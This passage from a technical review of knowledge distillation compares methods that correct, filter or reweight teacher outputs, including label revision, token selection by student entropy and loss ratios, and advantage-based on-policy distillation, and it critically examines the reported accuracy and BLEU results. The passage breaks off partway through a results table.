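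In *Knowledge Distillation with Refined Logits*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) train the student on two separate targets instead of constructing a corrected distribution. The student learns to give the true class as much probability as the teacher gave its top answer, which here is 0.50. It also learns the teacher's relative probabilities for the classes that the teacher ranked below the true one, so the lower the teacher ranks the true class, the less of the teacher's ranking the student learns. In the example, only "rabbit" is left, so there is nothing to compare. If the teacher had ranked "cat" second, the student would still have learned how much more likely "dog" was than "rabbit".

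### How much correction adds

In Lan and colleagues' ablation on CIFAR-100, replacing KL with squared error raised accuracy from 74.12% to 74.34%, and adding label revision raised it to 75.33%, so revision accounts for 0.99 of the 1.21 points gained. Their best result for this pair of networks, a gain of 2.48 points, also includes data selection and a larger weight on the teacher's correct predictions. Raising that weight from 1 to 4 added 0.84 points.

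Random variation may account for part of these differences. When the researchers varied the weight on the corrected examples, accuracy was 76.31% at 0.1, 75.09% at 0.5 and 75.76% at 1. It fell and then rose for no obvious reason, even though the CIFAR-100 results are averages of three runs. On ImageNet, label revision added only 0.17 and 0.07 points to plain distillation, each measured in a single run.

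Sun and colleagues trained students with several correction rules themselves and took the results for other methods from earlier work. These are their ImageNet accuracies:

| Method | ResNet34 → ResNet18 | ResNet50 → MobileNetV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 69.75% | 68.87% |
| Plain distillation | 71.03% | 70.50% |
| Swap | 71.17% | 70.98% |
| Label revision | 70.29% | 71.76% |
| Decoupled distillation | 71.70% | 72.05% |
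| Sun and colleagues' method | 71.91% | 72.75% |

Label revision was 0.74 points worse than plain distillation for one pair and 1.26 points better for the other. The swap helped slightly for both pairs.

The most informative comparison is with decoupled distillation, which trains the student separately on the probability of the true class and on the relative probabilities of the others, without checking whether the teacher is right. Sun and colleagues' method reduces to decoupled distillation when the teacher is always correct, so the difference between the two methods' results is a reasonable estimate of what correction adds. On ImageNet, the differences were 0.21 and 0.70 points. Across 12 pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, Sun and colleagues' method beat plain distillation by an average of 2.0 points but decoupled distillation by only 0.3, so most of the improvement over plain distillation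 apparently came from splitting the loss.

Even that 0.3 may depend on tuning. *REDistill* compares the same methods on 14 pairs of networks, keeping each method's settings the same for all pairs. With these fixed settings, Sun and colleagues' method did worse than decoupled distillation on 11 of the 14 pairs.

*Learning from imperfect teachers* also introduces a new way of splitting the loss, and reports results for the split with and without the top-k correction. It uses two datasets, one of recordings from city locations in ten classes and one of bird calls in 264 classes. The researchers trained both teacher and student on a small share of the labels. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

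| Dataset and share of labels | Whole method over plain distillation | Correction alone |
|---|---|---|
| City sounds, 5% | +0.63 | +0.78 |
| City sounds, 10% | +1.40 | +0.87 |
| City sounds, 25% | +1.25 | +0.15 |
| Bird calls, 10% | +0.07 | −0.06 |
| Bird calls, 25% | +0.20 | −0.51 |
| Bird calls, 50% | +1.84 | +0.12 |

The correction helped on city sounds, especially when labels were scarce. On bird calls it made little difference or did slight harm, even though the teacher trained with the fewest labels got only 7.3% of the test recordings right. That teacher had trained on the same recordings as the student, so it may have made far fewer errors on them than on the test set.

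### Very large gains and a claim of novelty

Zhang and colleagues report much larger gains from combining dropping with bias rectification. Their ablation used CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 teacher with 79.34% accuracy.

| Training | ResNet-18 student | MobileNetV2 student |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 71.56% | 69.35% |
| Dropping wrong predictions | 79.70% | 79.85% |
| Rectifying wrong predictions | 73.86% | 71.27% |
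| Both | 81.50% | 80.45% |

Dropping alone added 8 to 10 points, far more than other trials would suggest. Sun and colleagues compared 15 distillation methods using the two architectures in the last column and a teacher of the same accuracy. Their best student reached 71.36%. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many training pictures their filter dropped. If the teacher classified most of the training pictures correctly, as CIFAR-100 classifiers often do, the filter would have had little to remove.

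Other accuracies in the paper also call for caution. It reports that the ResNet-18 without distillation reaches 69.75% on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, two very different datasets. Yuan and colleagues had measured 75.87% for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. The paper also gives two accuracies for the complete method with the same teacher and student, 81.50% in one comparison and 78.81% in another.

The training schedule makes the results harder still to explain. Its loss is:

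L = (1 − γ) · (label term + correct predictions) + γ · rectified predictions

The weight γ rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, the student learns almost entirely from pictures that the teacher misclassified. A teacher that had fitted the training set would misclassify very few of them. Until someone reproduces these gains, they are weak evidence for dropping.

Zhang and colleagues also wrongly describe their method as the first that lets a student surpass its teacher. *JetCoRD* cites the 2018 work on Born-Again Networks, in which students improved by learning from teachers with the same architecture. Such a teacher is the same network trained on labels, so a student that improves on ordinary training also improves on its teacher. In Xu and colleagues' 2020 tests, a ShuffleNetV1 student reached 77.40%, while its teacher reached 76.46%. Zhang and colleagues' own table of earlier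 methods includes a VGG-8 student with 74.84% and a teacher with 74.64%.

### Losses meant to limit outliers

Robust statistics offers a way to handle bad teacher outputs without testing each one for correctness. The idea is to choose a loss in which an extreme disagreement has limited influence. *REDistill* replaces KL with the power divergence:

D(teacher, student) = 1 / (λ(λ + 1)) · Σ_k p_teacher(k) · [(p_teacher(k) / p_student(k))^λ − 1]

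As λ approaches 0, this becomes the KL divergence. *REDistill* uses λ = 2/3 and presents it as a way to reduce the weight of unreliable teacher outputs.

The gradient shows that a positive λ does the opposite when the student strongly disagrees with a confident teacher. Suppose the teacher is certain of an answer to which the student gives a probability of q. KL pulls that answer's logit upward with a strength of 1 − q. The power divergence multiplies this by q^(−λ) / (1 + λ):

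| Student's probability q | KL | λ = 2/3 | λ = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.51 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 12.80 | 0.20 |

If the teacher is confidently wrong and the student assigns the wrong answer only 1% probability, the loss with λ = 2/3 pulls the student toward the error about 13 times as strongly as KL does. High temperatures reduce this effect by flattening both distributions. A negative λ would limit the pull, but the paper's ablation covers only values from 0 to 2.

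The loss still produced better students. Substituting it for KL in plain distillation raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.15 to 1.08 points for all 14 pairs of networks. When the researchers varied λ within decoupled distillation for one pair, accuracy was 77.11% at λ = 0, peaked at 77.52% at λ = 2/3 and fell to 76.31% at λ = 2. On ImageNet, the method beat decoupled distillation by 0.30 and 0.93 points, but the best earlier method by only 0.09 and 0.13 points.

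The gains therefore probably do not come from resisting the teacher's errors. More plausibly, the teachers were right on most of the training pictures, so pulling the student harder toward them where it disagreed usually moved it toward the correct answer. Separate results for examples the teacher got right and wrong could settle the question, but *REDistill* does not report them.

### What wrong predictions still teach

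Critics of dropping the teacher's wrong predictions argue that these can still contain useful information about similar classes. A teacher that mistakes a leopard for something else may still give "tiger" a high probability. Sun and colleagues found that a trained classifier kept sensible similarities like this on CIFAR-100 whether or not its top answer was right. Xu and colleagues' results support the argument, though their filter acted on a different task.

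The city recordings provide some evidence from a task closer to ordinary classification. With k = 1, the top-k rule becomes a full swap whenever the teacher is wrong. Students trained this way did 0.7 to 2.0 points worse than with k = 2, which leaves the teacher's top answer in place. But k also determines how the method splits the loss, so the swap may not account for the whole difference.

The usual reply to this objection is to correct the teacher's output, which can remove the error and keep the similarities between classes. Some correction rules preserve those similarities better than others. In the cat example, the teacher gave "fox" a higher probability than "dog", but the swap and bias rectification both reverse that order. Label revision reduces the probabilities of all the wrong classes by the same factor, so "fox" remains five-thirds as likely as "dog". Sun and colleagues object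 that even label revision separates the true class from classes that resemble it. Their masking avoids this by setting no target for any class the teacher ranked above the true one.

The lost similarities may not matter much in practice. The swap distorts the ranking, but it still beat plain distillation in 10 of Sun and colleagues' 12 pairs on CIFAR-100, with an average gain of about 0.4 points across all 12. A better test would compare dropping with correction, with the label term kept in both. Zhang and colleagues' ablation comes closest, and combining dropping with correction did better there, but the doubts about their results apply here too.

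### Teachers that make few errors in training

A filter that relies on training labels can remove only the errors the teacher makes on training examples. Mason-Williams and colleagues' first TinyImageNet teachers were right on 99.98% of 100,000 training pictures, so a correctness filter would have acted on about 20 pictures. One of these teachers was wrong on almost 40% of the test pictures. The filter would have barely changed the student's training and revealed almost nothing about where the teacher fails.

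Sun and colleagues use this argument to explain why their method seemed to help more on ImageNet, where teachers fit the training set less closely, than on CIFAR-100. Their method beat decoupled distillation by 0.21 and 0.70 points on ImageNet and by an average of 0.32 points on CIFAR-100, which supports the argument only weakly. In a separate test with three teachers weaker than the student, the gain rose from 0.43 to 0.69 points as the teacher's test accuracy fell from 74.64% to 72.34%. That fits the argument, but three teachers are too few to establish a trend.

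A teacher with so few training errors may not need a filter, but only if the student trains on the same pictures. These TinyImageNet teachers passed on very little error. On new or unlabelled pictures, the teacher would make many more errors, and the filter would have no labels to find them with.

A teacher can also give the correct top answer while following a mistaken rule. Hinton and colleagues' student model learned to recognise 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. A teacher's blind spot could pass to a student in the same way, through examples that any correctness filter would keep.

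A filter acts on more pictures when the teacher is trained with augmentation, meaning on distorted copies of the pictures. With the TinyImageNet teachers that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained this way, a filter would act on about 16% of the pictures it processed instead of 0.02%. But these teachers also passed on far more of their errors, and the researchers did not test whether a filter would have prevented this. Errors on distorted pictures may also differ from those the teacher makes on clean, unfamiliar ones.

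The published comparisons do not show whether augmentation helps. According to *REDistill*, Sun and colleagues' original results used data augmentation. Without it, their method lost much of its advantage, and for one pair of networks it did worse than plain distillation. But *REDistill* also used the same settings for every pair, so either change could explain the weaker results.

A more direct solution would be to keep some labeled pictures out of the teacher's training. If a developer held out 10,000 of the TinyImageNet training pictures and the teacher got 40% of them wrong, the filter would have about 4,000 errors to work with instead of 20, and they would resemble the errors the teacher makes on test pictures. The teacher would have 10% less training data, which might make it slightly worse. To use every label, the developer could instead train two teachers on different halves of the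 pictures and let each teach the student only on the half it had not seen. None of the ablations described here tried either arrangement.

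## Trials that select by what the student lacks

Removing the teacher's errors still leaves many correct targets that the student has already learned. Other rules skip these and use the teacher mainly on examples or tokens where the student does badly. Researchers often report that this produces better students and takes less compute.

### Ways to measure what the student lacks

One signal of what the student lacks is its cross-entropy on a token, which is high when the student gives the correct token a low probability. Measuring it requires knowing the correct token, which in ordinary text is just the next token.

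The student's entropy measures how spread out its probabilities are, and it needs no correct answer:

entropy = −Σ_k p_student(k) · ln p_student(k)

A student that is certain of one token has an entropy of zero, even if the token is wrong.

Neither signal involves the teacher. *DA-KD* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the student's cross-entropy by the teacher's. For a single token, a ratio above 1 means the teacher gives the correct token a higher probability than the student does. *Continual Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies this test to every word, in a method called knowledge filtration. Roth and colleagues divided pictures between a teacher and a copy of the student in a similar way.

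These signals can select quite different tokens. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference answer is "The capital is Canberra". Suppose also that the student assigns equal probability to four opening words and has two candidates at each later position.

| Correct token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Student's entropy | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
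| The | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.86 |
| capital | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 2.54 |
| Canberra | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 21.9 |

If each rule keeps two of the four tokens, student entropy selects "The" and "capital", while the loss ratio selects "is" and "Canberra". Entropy misses the student's worst mistake because the student gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.90, which makes the entropy low. It selects the opening word instead, where several choices would be fine and the teacher's prediction adds little. The ratio catches the mistake, but it also selects "is", which the student already predicts well, because dividing one tiny loss by another can give a large number.

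*DDK* (Jiaheng Liu, Chenchen Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how far the student trails the teacher in each subject area and adjusts the mix of training data accordingly. *LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of token difficulty that is updated as the student learns, so the selection changes during training.

### Hard and easy words in translation

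In *Selective Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2021) tested several signals for choosing which words the student should learn from the teacher. They tested them on English–German translation, with a teacher and student of the same architecture. The student trained on the reference labels for every word but on the teacher's outputs for only half of them. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

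| Words on which the student learned from the teacher | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 27.29 |
| All | 28.14 |
| Random half | 28.18 |
| Half with the highest student cross-entropy | 28.42 |
| Half with the lowest student cross-entropy | 27.78 |
| Half where the teacher gave the correct word the most probability | 27.97 |
| Half where the teacher gave the correct word the least probability | 28.00 |

Students trained on a random half of the teacher's signal did as well as those trained on all of it. Students trained on the hard half scored 0.64 points higher than those trained on the easy half, a statistically significant difference, but only 0.24 points higher than those trained on the random half.

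Sorting words by the teacher's probability for the correct word produced two halves that scored almost the same, which is some evidence against selecting by reliability here. But both scored about 0.2 points below the random half, which is odd because together they make up the whole. Differences of this size may therefore be partly noise.

The researchers refined the method by ranking each word against 30,000 recent ones instead of only those in the current batch. This raised the score to 28.57, which is 0.43 points above full distillation. On Chinese–English translation, selection added 0.41 points. For that test, the researchers fixed the share of selected words in advance at the value they had chosen for German.

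Wang and colleagues also found that the gradients from the teacher and the label agreed less often on easy words. This may follow from the standard loss. If the student gives the correct word a probability of 0.95 and the teacher gives it 0.85, training on the label raises the student's probability, while training on the teacher's output lowers it. On a hard word, both usually raise it.

### Comparing teacher and student word by word

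Zhang and colleagues wanted to improve a translation model with other people's published models as teachers, one after another. Some of these teachers were worse than the student. At each word of a known translation, the method compares the probabilities that the teacher and student give to the correct word. In the paper's example, the teacher gives "Prof." 0.6 and the student gives it 0.1, so the student learns from the teacher. For "will", the teacher gives 0.3 and the student 0.5, so an extra loss term pushes the student away from the teacher's output. Another term keeps the student close to its state before training with this teacher.

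The researchers tested the method with sequences of four teachers, the last two of which had trained on little data. The student's average score rose from 29.48 to 31.18, whereas plain distillation lowered it to 22.39. Their ablation shows that either protection would have prevented most of this damage:

| Training | BLEU after four teachers |
|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 22.39 |
| Word-by-word test, no tie to the earlier student | 29.94 |
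| Tie to the earlier student, teacher used on every word | 30.31 |
| Tie, with the teacher dropped where it was worse | 30.54 |
| Full method | 31.18 |

Once the tie was in place, dropping the words on which the teacher was worse added only 0.23 points. Pushing the student away from the teacher on those words added another 0.64.

The researchers also shuffled a good model's outputs among different sentences to create a teacher that was confidently wrong about almost everything. Plain distillation from this teacher lowered the student's average score from 29.48 to 18.36, but the student trained with the full method stayed at 29.48. The unchanged score is surprising, since further training usually changes a score slightly. Still, the experiment indicates that a developer with reference answers can protect a student from confident errors. Because the method tests each word separately, it should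 also catch a teacher's blind spot if the reference translations include examples of it.

### Nine signals compared on one student

Tavor and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of selection signals. They distilled Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, into Qwen3-1.7B on 80 million tokens of educational web text. Each rule selected 20% of the token positions in every text. The loss had no label term, so the student did not train on the other 80%. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs, on five tests of reasoning, mathematics and word prediction. It also gives perplexity on the word-prediction test.

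| Positions used | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 61.9% | – | 12.2 |
| All (full distillation) | 64.4% | 0.20 | 7.3 |
| Random | 64.2% | 0.15 | 7.7 |
| Highest student entropy | 64.8% | 0.14 | 6.9 |
| Highest student entropy plus KL | 65.1% | 0.13 | 6.8 |
| Highest KL(teacher, student) | 64.5% | 0.16 | 7.2 |
| Highest KL(student, teacher) | 64.7% | 0.10 | 6.8 |
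| Highest loss ratio | 64.6% | 0.02 | 6.5 |
| Highest loss ratio plus student entropy | 64.6% | 0.06 | 6.7 |
| Highest student cross-entropy | 63.8% | 0.16 | 8.1 |
| Highest teacher cross-entropy | 63.4% | 0.30 | 9.3 |
| Highest teacher entropy | 63.2% | 0.68 | 9.4 |

Selecting by student entropy beat full distillation by 0.4 points and random selection by 0.6. The advantage over full distillation is probably real given the variation between runs, but there were only three runs. That advantage is also small compared with the 2.5 points that full distillation added to the original student.

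The poor result for teacher entropy is not evidence against reliability filtering, because that rule selected the tokens on which the teacher was least sure, which a reliability filter would avoid. Selecting by teacher cross-entropy similarly picked the tokens on which the teacher gave the correct answer the lowest probability. If anything, both results suggest that unreliable targets are less useful. But the comparison did not test selecting the tokens on which the teacher was most sure. That might also do badly, because the student probably knows many of them already.

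Selecting tokens by student cross-entropy did worse than selecting them at random, although it had been the best signal in Wang and colleagues' translation experiments. Those experiments used more of the words and kept the label on all of them. In translation, the source sentence also determines much of the output, whereas web text contains names and numbers that no model could predict, and student cross-entropy selects many of these. Dividing student cross-entropy by the teacher's lowers the rank of tokens that are hard for both models, and doing so raised accuracy from 63.8% to 64.6%.

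Accuracy also depended on how a rule used student entropy. It fell to 63.0% when the researchers sampled positions at random in proportion to that entropy. They suggest that a few positions with extreme entropy, often near the beginning of a text, took up too much of the budget.

### Worse results on mathematics

The advantage disappeared when Tavor and colleagues distilled the same models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original student solved 68.2% of the test problems. Full distillation raised this to 71.6%, random selection to 70.2% and student entropy to 69.5%. The three runs of full distillation had a standard deviation of 0.90, compared with about 0.1 for the other two methods, so the disadvantage of student entropy is clearer against random selection than against full distillation.

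Full distillation also did better when the student wrote the solutions itself, scoring 70.6% against 70.0%. Training only on selected tokens from the examples with the highest average student entropy gave 71.2%, but with a standard deviation of 1.00.

The researchers think GSM8K may be too small for selection to help. Another possibility is that the student makes some of its arithmetic mistakes confidently. Selection by entropy would skip these, as it skipped "Canberra", and the student's loss had no label term to correct them.

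### Better accuracy or cheaper training

The main benefit in Tavor and colleagues' experiments was that training took less time and memory. Selecting positions by student entropy shortened a run from 21 hours 10 minutes to 15 hours 47 minutes and reduced peak memory by 18%. Part of the saving came from reorganising the code, which shortened the run to 19 hours 37 minutes without skipping any tokens. The savings from position selection are limited because both models still have to process the whole text.

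Selecting whole examples saved much more time. Training the student only on the 20% of texts with the highest average student entropy took 7 hours, including 2 hours to score the texts, instead of almost 23. Accuracy was 64.2%, slightly below full distillation. But a random 20% of the texts gave 64.0% and needed no scoring, so a developer could get most of this saving without measuring what the student lacks.

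The researchers also tried selecting texts and positions while storing only a sample of the teacher's probabilities. Accuracy was 64.4%, the same as with full distillation, and the run took under 9 hours, or about 4 once the teacher's outputs had been stored. They calculate that storage for 100 billion tokens would fall from 10,000 terabytes to 3.84, mostly because of sampling the probabilities.

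He et al. report a larger gain, a 2% improvement in quality over earlier methods with half the training compute. Their method also uses a new loss, so some of the gain may come from the loss rather than the selection.

### Keeping what the student can already follow

Some methods do nearly the opposite and avoid the tokens or examples that are hardest for the student. In the method of Huang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SelecTKD*, the student proposes its most probable token at each position. If that token is among the teacher's five most probable, the position gets full weight in the loss. Otherwise its weight is 0.01. A second version draws five random proposals from the student's distribution and accepts each with this probability:

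min(1, teacher's probability / student's probability)

The position gets full weight if at least one proposal passes.

Huang and colleagues, who presented the work at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, tested it by distilling Qwen2-7B into Qwen2-1.5B. Another language model compared each student's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Students trained with plain distillation won 41.2% of the comparisons, while those trained with the single-proposal version won 43.1% and those trained with the random version won 43.3%. Adding selection to DistiLLM-2, the strongest existing method they tried, raised the win rate from 58.7% to 59.5%. Selection also improved results on mathematics and code. Their ablation does not include a student trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens, so it is unclear how much the choice of tokens contributed.

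The rule never uses the correct answer, so it measures agreement between the models, not the teacher's reliability. Suppose the student correctly proposes "Canberra" as Australia's capital, while the teacher gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.1. "Canberra" is in the teacher's top five, so the position gets full weight and the student moves toward "Sydney". If the student proposes a word that the teacher considers very unlikely, the rule removes almost all of the teacher's correction, even when the teacher is right.

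Removing the targets furthest from the student may still help a small student that cannot match its teacher everywhere, by reducing the capacity gap. As Huang and colleagues increased the teacher's size, students trained by plain distillation eventually got worse, while students trained with SelecTKD kept improving.

In *Less is More*, Liu and Zhang (2025) select whole examples by what they call the student's reflections. The student answers each training prompt, and the researchers rank the examples by how closely its answer matches the reference and how low its loss is. They discard the hardest 25% and introduce the rest in three stages, from easy to hard. With a 3-billion-parameter student, this method raised a score for overlap with reference answers from 22.56 to 26.07 and shortened training by 35%. Across seven loss functions, the gains were 0.25 to 2.84 points on GSM8K and 0.17 to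 0.91 on a programming test.

Discarding examples probably does not explain these gains. When Liu and Zhang varied how much data they kept, students did better with more data, though the last additions helped little. The order of the examples, or the changes to temperature and label weight during training, may have mattered more. Their ablations cannot settle this, because two of their tables give identical figures for different experiments. For example, the results for keeping the temperature and label weight fixed are the same as those for training from hard to easy.

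### When both models find the same things hard

Selecting by need is risky mainly because the student may be unsure about the same tokens the teacher gets wrong. Suppose a teacher is right on 90% of 1,000 tokens but on only 60% of the 200 tokens where the student is most unsure. A rule that selects those 200 keeps 80 of the teacher's 100 errors but only 120 of its 900 correct answers, which raises the share of wrong targets from 10% to 40%.

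Such a rule could still improve the student. If the student was right on only 30% of those tokens, copying the teacher would double its accuracy there. But the student would also learn many of the teacher's mistakes.

There is evidence that the same examples are hard for different models. Wang and colleagues sampled 100,000 words and found that the teacher's entropy was generally higher on those that were hard for the student. They considered this useful because a more spread-out distribution gives more information about the alternatives to the correct word, but it may also mean that the teacher was less reliable on those words. *EA-KD* (Su, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats examples with high teacher and student entropy as valuable and gives them more weight.

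Lu and Liu found that distillation helped even on tokens that both the teacher and the control student got wrong. Even when a teacher is wrong, it can give the correct token more probability than the student does. Distillation is riskier where the teacher has a blind spot.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tavor and colleagues counted how many of the teacher's errors their students copied, so a student selected for higher average accuracy could have copied more of those errors than one trained by full distillation.

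Comparing the two models' losses reduces this risk wherever the correct token is known. Its selections also differ from those based on student entropy. When Tavor and colleagues ranked training texts by student entropy and by two measures that involve the teacher, the student-entropy selection overlapped with the other two by only 22.0% and 12.5%. Chance would give 20% if each ranking selected a fifth of the texts, as in their main tests, and if overlap means the share of selected texts in common. In that case, student entropy would barely help identify the texts where the teacher has most to offer.

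In *Distilling What Matters*, Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) try to account for both the student's need and the teacher's reliability without using correct answers. In one of their tests, distillation produced a median improvement of 4% where the teacher was confident but only 0.5% where it was uncertain. They estimate uncertainty by running each model several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its predictions vary. Their rule skips a training update if the teacher is unusually uncertain compared with its own past while the student is not.

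This rule keeps an unsure teacher from overwriting what the student already knows, but the update still goes ahead when both models are unusually uncertain. The update also goes ahead when the teacher is confidently wrong, because the rule detects only errors that come with uncertainty.

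## Trials that weight the teacher by its effect on the student's success

A teacher's advice can make the student worse even when it is correct and covers something the student lacks. This happens when the teacher tends to use an approach that it can complete but the student can't. For example, a teacher might start a geometry problem with complex numbers and nearly always succeed that way. A student that copies this start may make a mistake a few lines later, although it could have solved the problem with ordinary coordinates.

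Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, reduce this to a task with two steps. The solver first takes a safe or a difficult route, then succeeds or fails on it. One version of their example has these probabilities:

| | Takes difficult route | Succeeds on difficult route | Succeeds on safe route | Succeeds overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
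| Teacher | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The teacher is better overall, but moving part of the way toward it hurts the student. Suppose the student's probabilities all shift toward the teacher's at the same pace. The student's overall success rate falls to 0.72 a quarter of the way and 0.70 halfway, because it takes the difficult route more often before it can handle that route. Its success rate returns to 0.82 only after seven-eighths of the way. A student that can match the teacher completely still gains, so the risk is greatest for small students and short training runs.

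### Replacing a single token

To see how often this happens in practice, Sabbaghi and colleagues had the student, Qwen3-1.7B, write 512 answers to mathematics problems. In each answer, they replaced one token with the teacher's most probable token and let the student finish from there. The external teacher was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The self-teacher was the student itself, given privileged information such as the solution.

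| Teacher | Position of the change | Wrong answer became right | Right answer became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Random | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| External | Greatest disagreement | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Self-teacher | Random | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| Self-teacher | Greatest disagreement | 9.0% | 9.6% |

At the point of greatest disagreement, the external teacher's token corrected about 49 of the 512 answers and made about 50 others wrong. Before training, the student solved 57% of held-out problems from the same collection. If it was equally accurate on these answers, the token corrected about 22% of its wrong answers and made about 17% of its right ones wrong.

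The teacher may not have caused all of these changes. The student always chose its most probable token when finishing the edited answers, so if it had sampled the original answers more randomly, some results would have changed without any edit. Even edits at random positions changed about 15% of results, although the two models probably agreed at most of those positions. A control in which the student rewrote the same passages starting from its own token would show how much of the change came from the teacher.

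In *Look Ahead Before You Distill*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on agents (models that take a series of actions) in simulated homes, online shops and science experiments. They took 1,000 failed attempts and, in each, replaced one whole student action with the teacher's at a point where the two disagreed strongly. The student then continued from there. The result improved in about 31% of attempts and got worse in about 19%, which is possible because a failed attempt can still earn partial reward. Replacing actions at random positions helped in only 6%. The test left out successful attempts, which the teacher's action could have made worse but not better, so the true balance is probably less favourable.

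Disagreement thus helps to find the points where the teacher's advice matters, but it is a poor guide to whether the advice will help.

### Weighting each step by its advantage

Sabbaghi and colleagues' method, Advantage-Based On-Policy Distillation (AOPD), weights the teacher's preferences by how they change the student's chance of success. It borrows three quantities from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own actions. For a partly written answer h and a possible next token a:

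- Q(h, a) is the student's average final reward if it writes a and then finishes the answer itself.
- V(h) is its average final reward if it chooses the next token itself as well.
- The advantage A(h, a) is Q(h, a) − V(h).

For a mathematics problem, the reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A token with an advantage of 0.3 therefore raises the student's chance of solving the problem by 30 percentage points. A token's advantage can be positive for one student and negative for another.

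Plain on-policy imitation, in the version that minimises KL(teacher, student), maximises this sum at each position of the student's answer:

Σ_a p_teacher(a) · log p_student(a)

AOPD adds the advantage:

Σ_a p_teacher(a) · A(h, a) · log p_student(a)

Training raises the probability of steps that help the student and lowers that of steps that hurt it. Both changes are larger for steps the teacher favours.

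Suppose the student can continue with step 1, after which it solves the problem 50% of the time, or step 2, after which it solves it 90% of the time. It chooses them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, so its overall success rate is 60% and the advantages are −0.1 and +0.3. The teacher's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Its average advantage is:

0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.02

The teacher leans slightly further than the student toward the step that is worse for the student, so imitating it lowers the student's success rate. For one update of size η, Sabbaghi and colleagues derive these changes in the average advantage of the student's next step, which in this example equal the changes in its success rate:

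imitation: η / (1 + η) · E[A]

AOPD: η · E[A²] / (1 + η · E[A])

E is the average under the teacher's probabilities. The average squared advantage is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09, or 0.026. A square cannot be negative, so the AOPD update cannot lower the expected reward. With η = 0.5, the results are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.750 | 0.250 | 60.0% |
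| After imitation | 0.767 | 0.233 | 59.3% |
| After AOPD | 0.717 | 0.283 | 61.3% |

The guarantee requires η to be small enough that no probability becomes negative. This matters most when the teacher gives a high probability to a harmful step that the student rarely takes, because the update would then remove more probability than the student gives that step. The proof also assumes that the advantages are exact and that the student can adjust its probabilities separately after every partial answer. A real network shares its parameters across all partial answers, so an update that improves its probabilities after one can make them worse after another.

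The proof works with any nonnegative weights in place of the teacher's probabilities, so it holds even for a terrible teacher. The reward protects the student, while the teacher only determines which steps the update changes most. Experiments have to determine whether that makes learning faster or better.

Unlike a correctness filter, AOPD pushes the student away from mistakes that lead to wrong final answers. A mistaken habit that never affects the reward has an advantage of zero, so in theory AOPD neither copies nor removes it.

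### Estimating the advantage

Measuring every advantage directly would mean trying many alternative tokens at every position and having the student finish the answer each time. AOPD instead uses complete answers that the student writes in the normal way, four per problem in the main experiments. It subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same problem from each answer's reward. If R is that difference, the estimate for each position is proportional to:

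R · [w · log p_student(a) − Σ_b p_teacher(b) · log p_student(b)]

Here a is the token the student wrote, b runs over all possible tokens, and w is the teacher's probability for a divided by the student's. The ratio w corrects for the token having been chosen by the student, not the teacher. Averaged over many answers, the first term gives the Q part of the advantage and the second gives the V part.

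If an answer succeeds, the estimate reinforces its tokens, especially those to which the teacher also gives high probability, and discourages the teacher's alternatives. If the answer fails, the estimate does the reverse. In the example above, suppose the student takes step 2 and succeeds while the other answers average 0.6. Then R is 0.4 and w is 0.2/0.25, or 0.8. Step 2 gets a weight of 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = +0.24, and step 1 gets 0.4 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.32.

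A single answer gives a very noisy estimate, because one final reward covers thousands of tokens. The ratio w can also become huge when the student writes a token it rarely chooses, so AOPD caps w at 4, which made training steadier. To match, it caps the teacher's probability for each token at four times the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.90 and the student gives it 0.01, AOPD treats the teacher's probability as 0.04. This limits how quickly the student can learn a token it almost never chooses.

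### Adding a reward term to imitation

A simpler way to use final rewards is to add a reward term to the ordinary imitation loss and train on both. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that this need not help. In the two-route task above, a small update changes the student's success rate in proportion to:

0.148 − 0.56 · λ

λ is the weight on imitation. The reward term contributes the positive part, but imitation pulls the student toward the difficult route, and the total is negative when λ is above about 0.26. A smaller λ would work here, but for any fixed λ, the researchers can make the difficult route so rare and so hard for the student that the combined update lowers its success rate. The result shows that the combination can fail, but not how often it does on real problems.

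### Gains and failures

In the main experiments, the student was again Qwen3-1.7B. The teacher was Qwen3-4B-Instruct for mathematics and Qwen3-8B for programming. The first three columns of the table are accuracies on mathematics problems, and the last two are scores on programming tests.

| Training | Open-Thoughts | AIME24 | HMMT | HumanEval | MultiPL-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 14.7 | 5.8 | 68.3 | 31.4 |
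| Rewards alone (GRPO) | 71.8 | 22.3 | 10.6 | 71.8 | 31.1 |
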